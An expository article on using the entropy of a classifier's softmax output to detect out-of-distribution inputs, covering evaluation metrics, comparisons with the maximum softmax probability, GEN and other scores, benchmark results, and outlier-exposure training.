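# Prediction entropy as a test for unfamiliar inputs, and the maximum entropy principle behind it

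## Classifier outputs, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when an input to a machine learning model is unlike the model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one class from a fixed list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that names a food even when a user uploads a selfie. The same behaviour can cause harm in a car or a hospital, and a working detector lets the system pass the unfamiliar input to a person instead. The detectors that need the least computation use only numbers the classifier already produces. One such detector uses Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

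### From an image to a posterior

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, and a photograph of a cat. The layers of the network turn the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these features for each class. Each sum is a raw number called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the total:

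$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) states that probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one.

The sum runs over only the trained classes. Suppose the same classifier receives a photograph of an airplane and produces logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.486 for cat, 0.295 for dog and 0.219 for horse. All of the probability goes to animals because the output has no option for "none of these". The closest output is one third for each class, but the classifier could also produce that for a photograph too dark to tell which of the three animals it shows.

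Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits and uses only the differences between them, so logits of −3, −6 and −7 give the same 0.936 for cat as the original 4, 1 and 0. An image that scores badly on all three classes can therefore still get a high probability for cat. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) attributes this problem to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. One alternative is to score each class separately. In a study of plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares a softmax classifier with one that has five separate yes-or-no outputs, all of which can be low at once.

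The vector of softmax probabilities is usually called the posterior. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) credits the speech researcher John Bridle with the justification that, in a well-trained classifier, the softmax outputs converge to the probability of each class given the input. The paper also warns that this reading often fails for "foreign" inputs, the kind discussed here. In Bayesian statistics, "posterior" often means a distribution over the model's parameters, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the term that way. From here on, "posterior" means the output vector for one input.

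### Training with cross-entropy

The weights that produce the logits are learned from labelled examples, nearly always with the cross-entropy loss. For one example with one correct class, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that class. The loss for the cat photograph above is 0.07. If the photograph had been labelled "horse", the same output would have given a loss of 4.07. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss.

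Labels normally put all the probability on one class, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a picture that could show either a dog or a fox might be labeled with a probability of one half for each. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains that minimizing cross-entropy amounts to choosing the weights that make the training labels most probable. It also describes the finished network as in effect a logistic regression (a classical statistical classifier) that works on learned features instead of hand-picked ones.

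This loss has no term for airplanes, so the posterior for an airplane comes from weights trained to separate cats, dogs and horses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds its critique on this point. Its example is a cat-dog classifier that mislabels an airplane with high confidence because the airplane happens to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs.

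### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the current version of a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for a data set of labelled animals, because a car picture labelled "car" never occurs in that data set.

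Data can differ from the training set in two ways. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, such as an airplane among images of animals. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as with worse light, a different camera, or drawings instead of photographs. Most benchmarks count only new classes as out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognize as a dog.

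That convention does not suit every use. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a cautious system should reject any input that deviates from its training data, even if it belongs to a familiar class. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), define OOD more broadly still, to include a dog of a breed missing from the training set. Flagging the blurry dog is therefore an error under some definitions and correct under others, so accuracy figures are comparable only when they use the same definition.

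Researchers also separate near OOD from far OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD images as those that also look different. The benchmark for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, follows this distinction. Its near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects. Its far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet because their content overlapped with CIFAR.

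Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far OOD by content for ImageNet-1K, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined. The grouping also varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues place iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, in the far group, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near.

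### From a score to a detector

A detector needs a score, which is one number for each input, and a threshold. If a higher score means a less familiar input, the detector flags everything at or above the threshold and accepts the rest. Moving the threshold up lets more unfamiliar inputs through, and moving it down flags more familiar ones. Two measures of quality, AUROC and FPR@95, deal with this trade-off differently, and ten invented scores are enough to show how:

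| Source | Scores, from least to most suspicious |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher, more suspicious score than a random ID input. The table's five OOD and five ID inputs form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.15 scores higher than two of the ID inputs, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. That is 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

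FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. It then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.15 and 0.50, so FPR@95 is 40%. Some papers instead report TNR@TPR95, which is one minus FPR@95, or 60% here.

FPR@95 depends heavily on the familiar inputs that look most unfamiliar. If the ID score of 0.60 were 0.75, AUROC would fall only from 84% to 80%, but FPR@95 would rise from 40% to 60%. The effect is smaller on a real test set, but it doesn't disappear. On CIFAR-10 the benchmark uses 9,000 ID test images, and the 450 that look most unfamiliar determine the threshold.

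Papers also differ on which inputs they treat as "positive". The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ID inputs as positive, which yields the FPR@95 just described. Version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the original table, that means flagging everything from 0.15 upwards, which includes three of the five ID inputs, so FPR@95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same either way, provided the sign of the score flips along with the labels.

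Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs with an FPR@95 of 40%. It flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

### The maximum softmax probability baseline

The standard baseline for new scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest number in the posterior. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treating a low value as a sign that the input may be misclassified or unfamiliar. The MSP is 0.936 for the cat photograph above and 0.486 for the airplane. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) uses the negative of the MSP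 so that, like other scores, it is higher for less familiar inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished the value of the MSP from how it ranks inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%, which makes no sense as a measure of confidence. But the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because real digits usually received even higher values. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar data, AUROC reached 95%. Detection was much worse when the unfamiliar data was close to the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, words from weblogs gave an AUROC of 61%, while guessing would give 50%.

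These early results come from the networks and test sets of the time. Zhang and colleagues later measured the MSP on harder sets with ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 85.2% |

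CIFAR-100 is the exception. With it, the MSP was slightly worse at detecting digits, textures and scenes than at detecting pictures of other objects, so an input that looks very different to a person does not reliably get a lower MSP.

Li and colleagues call the MSP "still highly competitive", which holds better on small data sets than on large ones. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, which averages over near and far sets, the MSP has an AUROC of 89.8% on CIFAR-10, against 92.5% for the best method. On ImageNet-1K, it has 81.6%, against 88.7% for ASH, a method that reshapes the network's features before scoring. But ASH has only 77.4% on CIFAR-10, far below the MSP, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found no method that is best everywhere. Park and colleagues take their MSP figures from OpenOOD v1.5, with OOD inputs as the positive class. The FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K is 57%, so a detector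 based on the MSP would have to flag more than half of the familiar images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

The MSP uses only the largest entry of the posterior. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses every entry, the divergence of the posterior from a uniform distribution, which they describe as similar to entropy. Its results were highly correlated with those of the MSP.

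## Shannon entropy as a score for unfamiliar inputs

Shannon entropy turns the whole posterior into one number, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes. For a posterior $p$ over $K$ classes it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. The posterior for the cat photograph, (0.936, 0.047, 0.017), has an entropy of 0.27 nats, and the posterior for the airplane, (0.486, 0.295, 0.219), has an entropy of 1.04 nats.

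Entropy is the cross-entropy loss to expect if the classifier's own probabilities are right. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.07 if the correct label is "cat", 3.07 if it is "dog" and 4.07 if it is "horse". The average of these losses, weighted by the posterior, is the entropy, 0.27. For the airplane, no label is correct, so the entropy cannot be read as an expected loss, although the formula still returns a number.

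Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one class has all the probability. It is highest, at $\ln K$, when every class has the same probability. The upper limit follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the posterior and the uniform distribution it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p)$$

This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the posterior is uniform. Therefore, the higher the entropy, the closer the posterior is to uniform.

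The limit is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. The airplane's 1.04 is almost the maximum for a classifier of three animals but would be low for one trained on ImageNet-1K. A threshold chosen for one classifier is therefore of little use for another. Dividing the entropy by $\ln K$ puts every classifier's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't change how each classifier ranks its inputs.

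The detection rule is to flag an input if its entropy reaches a threshold, which an operator can set from held-out familiar inputs alone.

### Entropy and the maximum softmax probability

With two classes, entropy adds nothing to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the larger probability is $m$, the other is $1-m$, and the entropy is

$$h(m) = -m \ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

This falls steadily as $m$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Both scores therefore rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR@95.

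With more than two classes, the remaining probability $1-m$ can go to one other class or be spread over several, and the MSP is the same either way. Suppose that, over ten classes, posterior A gives 0.6 to one class and 0.4 to another, while posterior B gives 0.7 to one class and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining nine. A's input scores as less familiar under the MSP, because 0.6 is lower than 0.7, but B's scores as less familiar under entropy, with 1.27 nats against 0.67.

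The reversal is easier to follow with the entropy split into two parts:

$$H(p) = h(m) + (1-m)\,H(q)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution over the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. The term $h(m)$ depends only on the MSP and is 0.67 for A and 0.61 for B. The remaining term is zero for A, because only one other class has any probability, and 0.3 × ln 9 = 0.66 for B.

Which order is better depends on the unfamiliar inputs. A blurry picture that could only be a cat or a dog might produce A, and an object that faintly resembles every trained class might produce B. Entropy does better if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce predictions like B, while the MSP does better if they tend to share features with exactly two trained classes.

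The two scores can differ more when there are more classes. With ten classes, an MSP of 0.5 is compatible with any entropy from 0.69 to 1.79 nats. With a thousand classes, the upper limit rises to 4.15 nats.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, entropy and the MSP perform almost equally well. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both scores for networks trained with six different losses, with CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 percentage points. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss and house numbers, entropy had an AUROC of 88.4% and the MSP 88.2%, while the standard deviation between training runs was more than 3 points. The paper's new loss raised entropy's AUROC to 94.9%, so the choice of loss mattered far more than the choice of score.

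The gap is wider on ImageNet-1K. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) tested six pretrained classifiers on four sets of unfamiliar images. Entropy had a higher average AUROC than the MSP on every classifier, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The larger number of classes is a plausible reason for the wider gap, though the networks and test sets differ too. The gain was less consistent at a fixed threshold, where entropy had a slightly worse FPR@95 on two of the six classifiers.

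### Temperature can change the order

Both scores depend on the temperature, the number that divides all logits before the softmax. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Applied to posteriors A and B, this gives:

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Entropy of A | Entropy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
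| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.10 |

At a temperature of 0.5, A is less familiar by both scores. At 2, B is less familiar by both. Only at 1 do they differ. A higher temperature raises all nine of B's small probabilities together, while A has just one rival to raise. (A real softmax never outputs an exact zero, but logits far below the top two come close enough.)

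At very low temperatures $T$, entropy ranks inputs by the gap between their two largest logits, and a smaller gap indicates a less familiar input. At very high temperatures, entropy is approximately $\ln K$ minus the variance of the logits divided by $2T^2$, so the ranking depends on how much the logits vary across all $K$ classes.

Monotone rescaling of the logits, as in calibration, can change the AUROC of the MSP because it can change how the MSP ranks inputs, as it does for A and B in the table. Liu and colleagues write that this AUROC should be unaffected, but that is true of the largest logit, which ranks inputs in the same order at any temperature.

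An AUROC for entropy therefore applies only to one classifier at one temperature. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tuned the temperature on familiar validation images before comparing logit-based scores. Liu and colleagues point out that ODIN, an older method that combines a high temperature with a small change to the input image, needs unfamiliar examples for this tuning. Some training losses, such as IsoMax, also build in a change of temperature.

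### Rényi, collision and guessing entropy

Shannon entropy belongs to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^\alpha$$

Orders below one give more weight to small probabilities, and orders above one give more weight to large ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches $-\ln m$, which ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. The MSP is thus one end of the same family, and the choice between it and entropy is a choice of how much the small probabilities should count. For the two posteriors over ten classes, the order changes between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$:

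| Order $\alpha$ | A | B | Less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.82 | B |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.67 | 1.27 | B |
| 2 (collision) | 0.65 | 0.69 | B |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | A |
| Infinite (MSP) | 0.51 | 0.36 | A |

The entropy of order 2, $-\ln \sum_k p_k^2$, is called collision entropy because $\sum_k p_k^2$ is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the posterior are the same. Guessing entropy, which is not a Rényi entropy, is the expected number of guesses needed to find the right class when trying classes from most to least probable. It is 1.4 guesses for A and 2.5 for B.

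### The generalized entropy score GEN

Liu and colleagues designed GEN for classifiers that expose only their output probabilities, as many commercial models do. It sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and adds up a function of the first $M$:

$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The recommended settings for ImageNet-1K are $\gamma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$, a tenth of the classes. The paper negates the score so that familiar inputs score higher. Without the negation, a higher value means a less familiar input, as with Shannon entropy.

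The argument for the small exponent is based on how classifiers are trained. Cross-entropy and most other losses are lowest when the posterior puts everything on the correct class, so an input close to the training data should get a nearly certain prediction. Even a small departure from certainty therefore suggests that the input may be unfamiliar, and a low $\gamma$ amplifies that departure. With two classes at 0.999 and 0.001, Shannon entropy is at 1% of its maximum, while GEN is at 58% of its own.

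This steepness cannot improve detection by itself. With two classes, GEN ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP. The exponent matters with more classes, because several tiny probabilities can then outweigh a somewhat larger one. Suppose a ten-class model gives one input a probability of 0.98 for the top class and 0.02 for a single rival, and gives a second input 0.99 for the top class, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine. The first input is less familiar by both the MSP and Shannon entropy, which is 0.098 nats against 0.078. By GEN, with all ten classes in the sum, the second is less familiar, at 5.19 against 1.35.

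The same property causes trouble when there are a thousand classes. If 900 of them each have a probability of one in a million, together they hold less than a thousandth of the total probability but add 226 to the score. No single class can add more than 0.87. If each of the 900 rose to two in a million, the score would go up by another 16, more than any ten classes could contribute together. Random fluctuations among the least likely classes would therefore outweigh the differences among the leading ones. For this reason, Liu and colleagues summed over only the $M$ most likely classes, and found that 100 were enough on ImageNet-1K.

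Liu and colleagues also prove that a class of entropies, including the untruncated GEN, measures distance from the uniform posterior, as Shannon entropy does. The truncated version that people use lacks this property. With the recommended settings, a posterior spread evenly over all thousand classes scores 50, while one spread evenly over only a hundred scores 63, so the uniform posterior does not rank as the least familiar.

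### GEN's results on ImageNet in 2023

Two other kinds of score use information that the posterior leaves out. The energy score is $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, computed from the logits $z_k$ before the softmax. It depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can differ between inputs that have the same posterior. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same posterior as logits of −3, −6 and −7, but their energies are −4.07 and 2.93. ViM, a feature-based score, combines the energy with the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. It requires access to training data and the network's internals.

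Liu and colleagues compared all of these on classifiers of several designs. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches using shared filters. The other three are transformers, which use attention to relate patches across the image.

| Classifier | MSP | Shannon entropy | Energy | GEN | ViM |
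|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 90.5 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 87.7 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 78.8 | 71.3 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Swin | 87.6 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Mean | 81.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 90.5 |

GEN was better than Shannon entropy on all six classifiers, and ViM was better than GEN on all six. Switching from the MSP to Shannon entropy accounts for 1.5 points of the 4.2-point difference between the MSP and GEN.

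Some of GEN's lead may come from tuning. Liu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and $M$ on the same test sets used for the results, and they acknowledge that this does not suit real applications. They therefore tested on two further sets of scene photographs, where GEN still came first among the scores that need no training data, but by only about 1 point of AUROC.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

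Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores. Eleven use the logits or probabilities; these include Shannon, Rényi, collision and guessing entropy, and GEN. The other eleven use features. The main experiments cover 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks and 40 vision transformers that were pretrained on a larger data set and then fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, to sort the unfamiliar sets into near, middle and far.

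They measured quality by how much risk of an undetected failure builds up as inputs are accepted from the most to the least trusted, rather than by AUROC. For each condition, they then looked for the group of top scores that did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

For both kinds of network, GEN and the MSP were among the best scores at finding familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled, but not at finding unfamiliar images. With VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were repeatedly the best scores for near sets. For far sets, the best were repeatedly scores that use the direction of the feature vector, its distance from decision boundaries or its similarity to training examples. With the transformers, most of the best scores for far sets measured the part of the feature vector that the main directions of the training features don't capture. Guessing entropy was also among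 the best there, but only when the training set was Tiny ImageNet.

GEN did much better in a comparison on ImageNet-1K from October 2026. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested fifteen existing scores on four classifiers, with two near and three far sets. CADRef, a feature-based score, had the best mean AUROC at 87.1%, and GEN came next. The table compares GEN with four other scores, again in percent:

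| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| Largest logit | 83.0 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 80.7 |

GEN's lead over the MSP is 4.0 points, nearly the same as in 2023, although most of the classifiers are different and only three of the five test sets are the same. Its lead over the largest logit is 1 point or less on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and 5 to 8 points on the two transformers. This difference partly reconciles the table with the VGG-13 results, where the largest logit and energy came out ahead on near sets.

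Other rankings were less stable. ViM was well ahead of GEN in 2023 and is slightly behind it here. Energy was the best output-based score on the ViT-B/16 design in 2023, with 94.9%, and is the worst in this table, with 70.7%. Some of the test sets differ, and networks of the same design can be trained differently, so a score's result on one classifier doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

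Gursoy and Mansard did not include plain Shannon entropy. In 2023 it scored between the MSP and GEN on every classifier, which suggests it would have scored a few points below GEN in their tests. They also tested ImageNet photographs with small alterations computed to make the classifier fail. GEN's mean AUROC fell to 63% on these images, and no score averaged more than 66%.

### Entropy measured inside the network

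Some methods with "entropy" in their name do not use the posterior. In *EOOD*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) measure entropy between successive blocks of layers. Each block turns one set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe the image, into another. Their score is the conditional entropy of a block's input given its output, which estimates how much information about the input the block loses. To choose the block, they cut training images into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffle the pieces and pick the one where conditional entropy best separates the shuffled images from the originals.

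On a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, this score averaged an AUROC of 95.9%, compared with 92.5% for the MSP. On ImageNet-1K, it was the best of seven methods with one network, at 82.9%, but with another it reached only 77.3%, below the energy score's 80.7%. These figures are not evidence about output entropy, because an image can produce an unusual value inside the network and still result in a confident, low-entropy posterior.

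## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive uncertain predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a classifier's prediction is across the classes it was trained on. A detector based on entropy works only if this uncertainty rises as inputs become less familiar. Li and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity of the input. For example, an ambiguous photograph from the training source can have high entropy even though it is a familiar kind of input.

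Even so, entropy detects unfamiliar images much better than guessing on most benchmarks, partly because networks trained in the ordinary way tend to respond weakly to images that lack the features they learned. Developers can also train a classifier to give uniform probabilities, which have the highest entropy, for examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### How missing features raise entropy

The last layer computes the logit $z_k$ from the feature vector $h$ and a vector of weights $v_k$ for class $k$. Leaving aside the constant that most networks add to each logit, the weighted sum is

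$$z_k = \|v_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

The length $\|h\|$ measures the overall strength of the features. The angle $\theta_k$ between the two vectors is small when the pattern of features matches the pattern for class $k$.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses this formula to explain why entropy can help detect unfamiliar inputs. If an input produces the same pattern of features at lower strength, every logit shrinks by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. The cat photograph, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, has an entropy of 0.27 nats. At half the feature strength, the logits are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the entropy is 0.75. At a quarter, the entropy is 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

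Convolutional networks often produce weaker features for unfamiliar images. Each filter responds most strongly when a patch of the image, or of an earlier layer's output, matches the filter's pattern. Training shapes the later filters to detect patterns that separate the trained classes, and the network discards most other information. An image without these patterns therefore tends to produce weak features. If it contains a few of them, they seldom occur in a combination that the network saw in training, so the angle to the nearest class is also larger.

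Pearce and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, a format that allows $2^{81}$ different images. They fed more than 100 million random images to a classifier and looked at the ones it classified most confidently. These images were noisy, but all contained features that resembled the digits.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) measured feature strength and entropy directly in another small digit classifier. The feature vector had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unknown images. Average entropy was about twenty times higher for unknown images, at 0.318 nats compared with 0.015 for digits. But 0.318 is only 14% of the maximum for ten classes, so most of these predictions were still fairly confident. Confidence on digits and unknown images also overlapped substantially. With a threshold on the largest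 probability that let through only 1% of characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the network accepted and correctly classified just 8% of the digits.

### What remains when the features fade

The constants left out of the formula above determine the prediction when the features are very weak. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that these constants, accumulated over the layers, give approximately the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction is each class's share of the training data.

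The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets of images and text, and tested them on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The difference was measured by training a separate small model to tell the training data from the test data. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the fixed prediction. In networks for digits and CIFAR-10, rotating the images or adding noise made the signal shrink in the later layers, because more of each feature vector lay in directions that the next layer's weights hardly respond to. There were exceptions, including images altered on purpose to mislead the network. Because the tests used changed conditions, such as drawings in place of photographs, the results are only indirect evidence about new classes.

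The fixed prediction has high entropy only if the training classes are roughly balanced. Suppose 90% of the training images are cats, 5% are dogs and 5% are horses. If a network predicts these proportions for an unfamiliar image, the prediction has an entropy of 0.39 nats, little more than a third of the maximum. The prediction for a familiar image that could be either a dog or a horse would have higher entropy.

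### What this requires of the features and weights

Weak features always flatten the posterior if the logits have no added constants. An unusual pattern of features reliably flattens it only when the classes' weight vectors are spread evenly. For three classes, the vectors must be equally long and 120 degrees apart. Pearce and colleagues prove that this even arrangement minimizes a regularized form of the cross-entropy loss under simplifying assumptions, and they find that trained networks come reasonably close to it. Networks with many classes match it less closely because related classes, such as dog breeds, share features.

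Researchers tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters by fixing them in several configurations and training the rest of the network on three digit classes. All versions classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread weights and the version that learned its own weights detected pictures of clothing well. Test accuracy therefore gives little indication of how well entropy will detect unfamiliar inputs.

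The unfamiliar input must also lack the features that the network learned. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that networks recognize unknown inputs mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports experiments consistent with it. For a classifier of handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets, which share many strokes with digits, were harder to detect than noise. For CIFAR-10, resized images of other objects were harder to detect than cropped ones, which kept less of the object's overall structure. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of missing familiar features, because noise and cropping may also add new ones.

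If the hypothesis is right, a model could confidently classify an image of a cat's face with airplane wings as "cat". The wings would change the posterior only if they altered a feature that contributes to some logit. *COSTARR* (2025) attributes this problem to small weights in the last layer, which suppress many features before any logit-based score can use them. It proposes combining the features from before and after this suppression.

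Pearce and colleagues estimated how often such overlap causes errors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets (two of digits, one of clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on the density of the training features in the last layer, which flags any unusual feature vector, reached 92.6%. They attributed the 7.4 points between this result and 100% to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. They attributed the 4.2-point gap between the two scores to confident extrapolation and ambiguous familiar images. The 7.4 points are probably an overestimate, since any flaw in the density model counts as overlap.

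Networks pretrained on ImageNet did far better, with an average AUROC of 99.5% for entropy. They had learned a wider range of features before fine-tuning, but the test was also easier because it used collections as different as satellite images, pets and flowers.

### Training on outliers with uniform targets

If ordinary training doesn't produce enough uncertainty, a developer can add unlabelled outliers to the training data and ask for a uniform posterior on them. For $K$ classes, with $\hat p(y\mid x)$ as the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ for input $x$, the loss is

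$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln \hat p(k\mid x)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over labelled images. The second term is the cross-entropy for an outlier whose label is spread evenly over all classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced this as the confidence loss. It wrote the second term as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the posterior, which differs only by the constant $\ln K$. Dhamija and colleagues used the same two terms in their entropic open-set loss. They reasoned that nothing is known about how an unknown input relates to the classes, so its posterior should have the greatest possible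 entropy. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed drawing the outliers from a large, diverse collection of real images or text. The approach is now usually called outlier exposure, after the paper.

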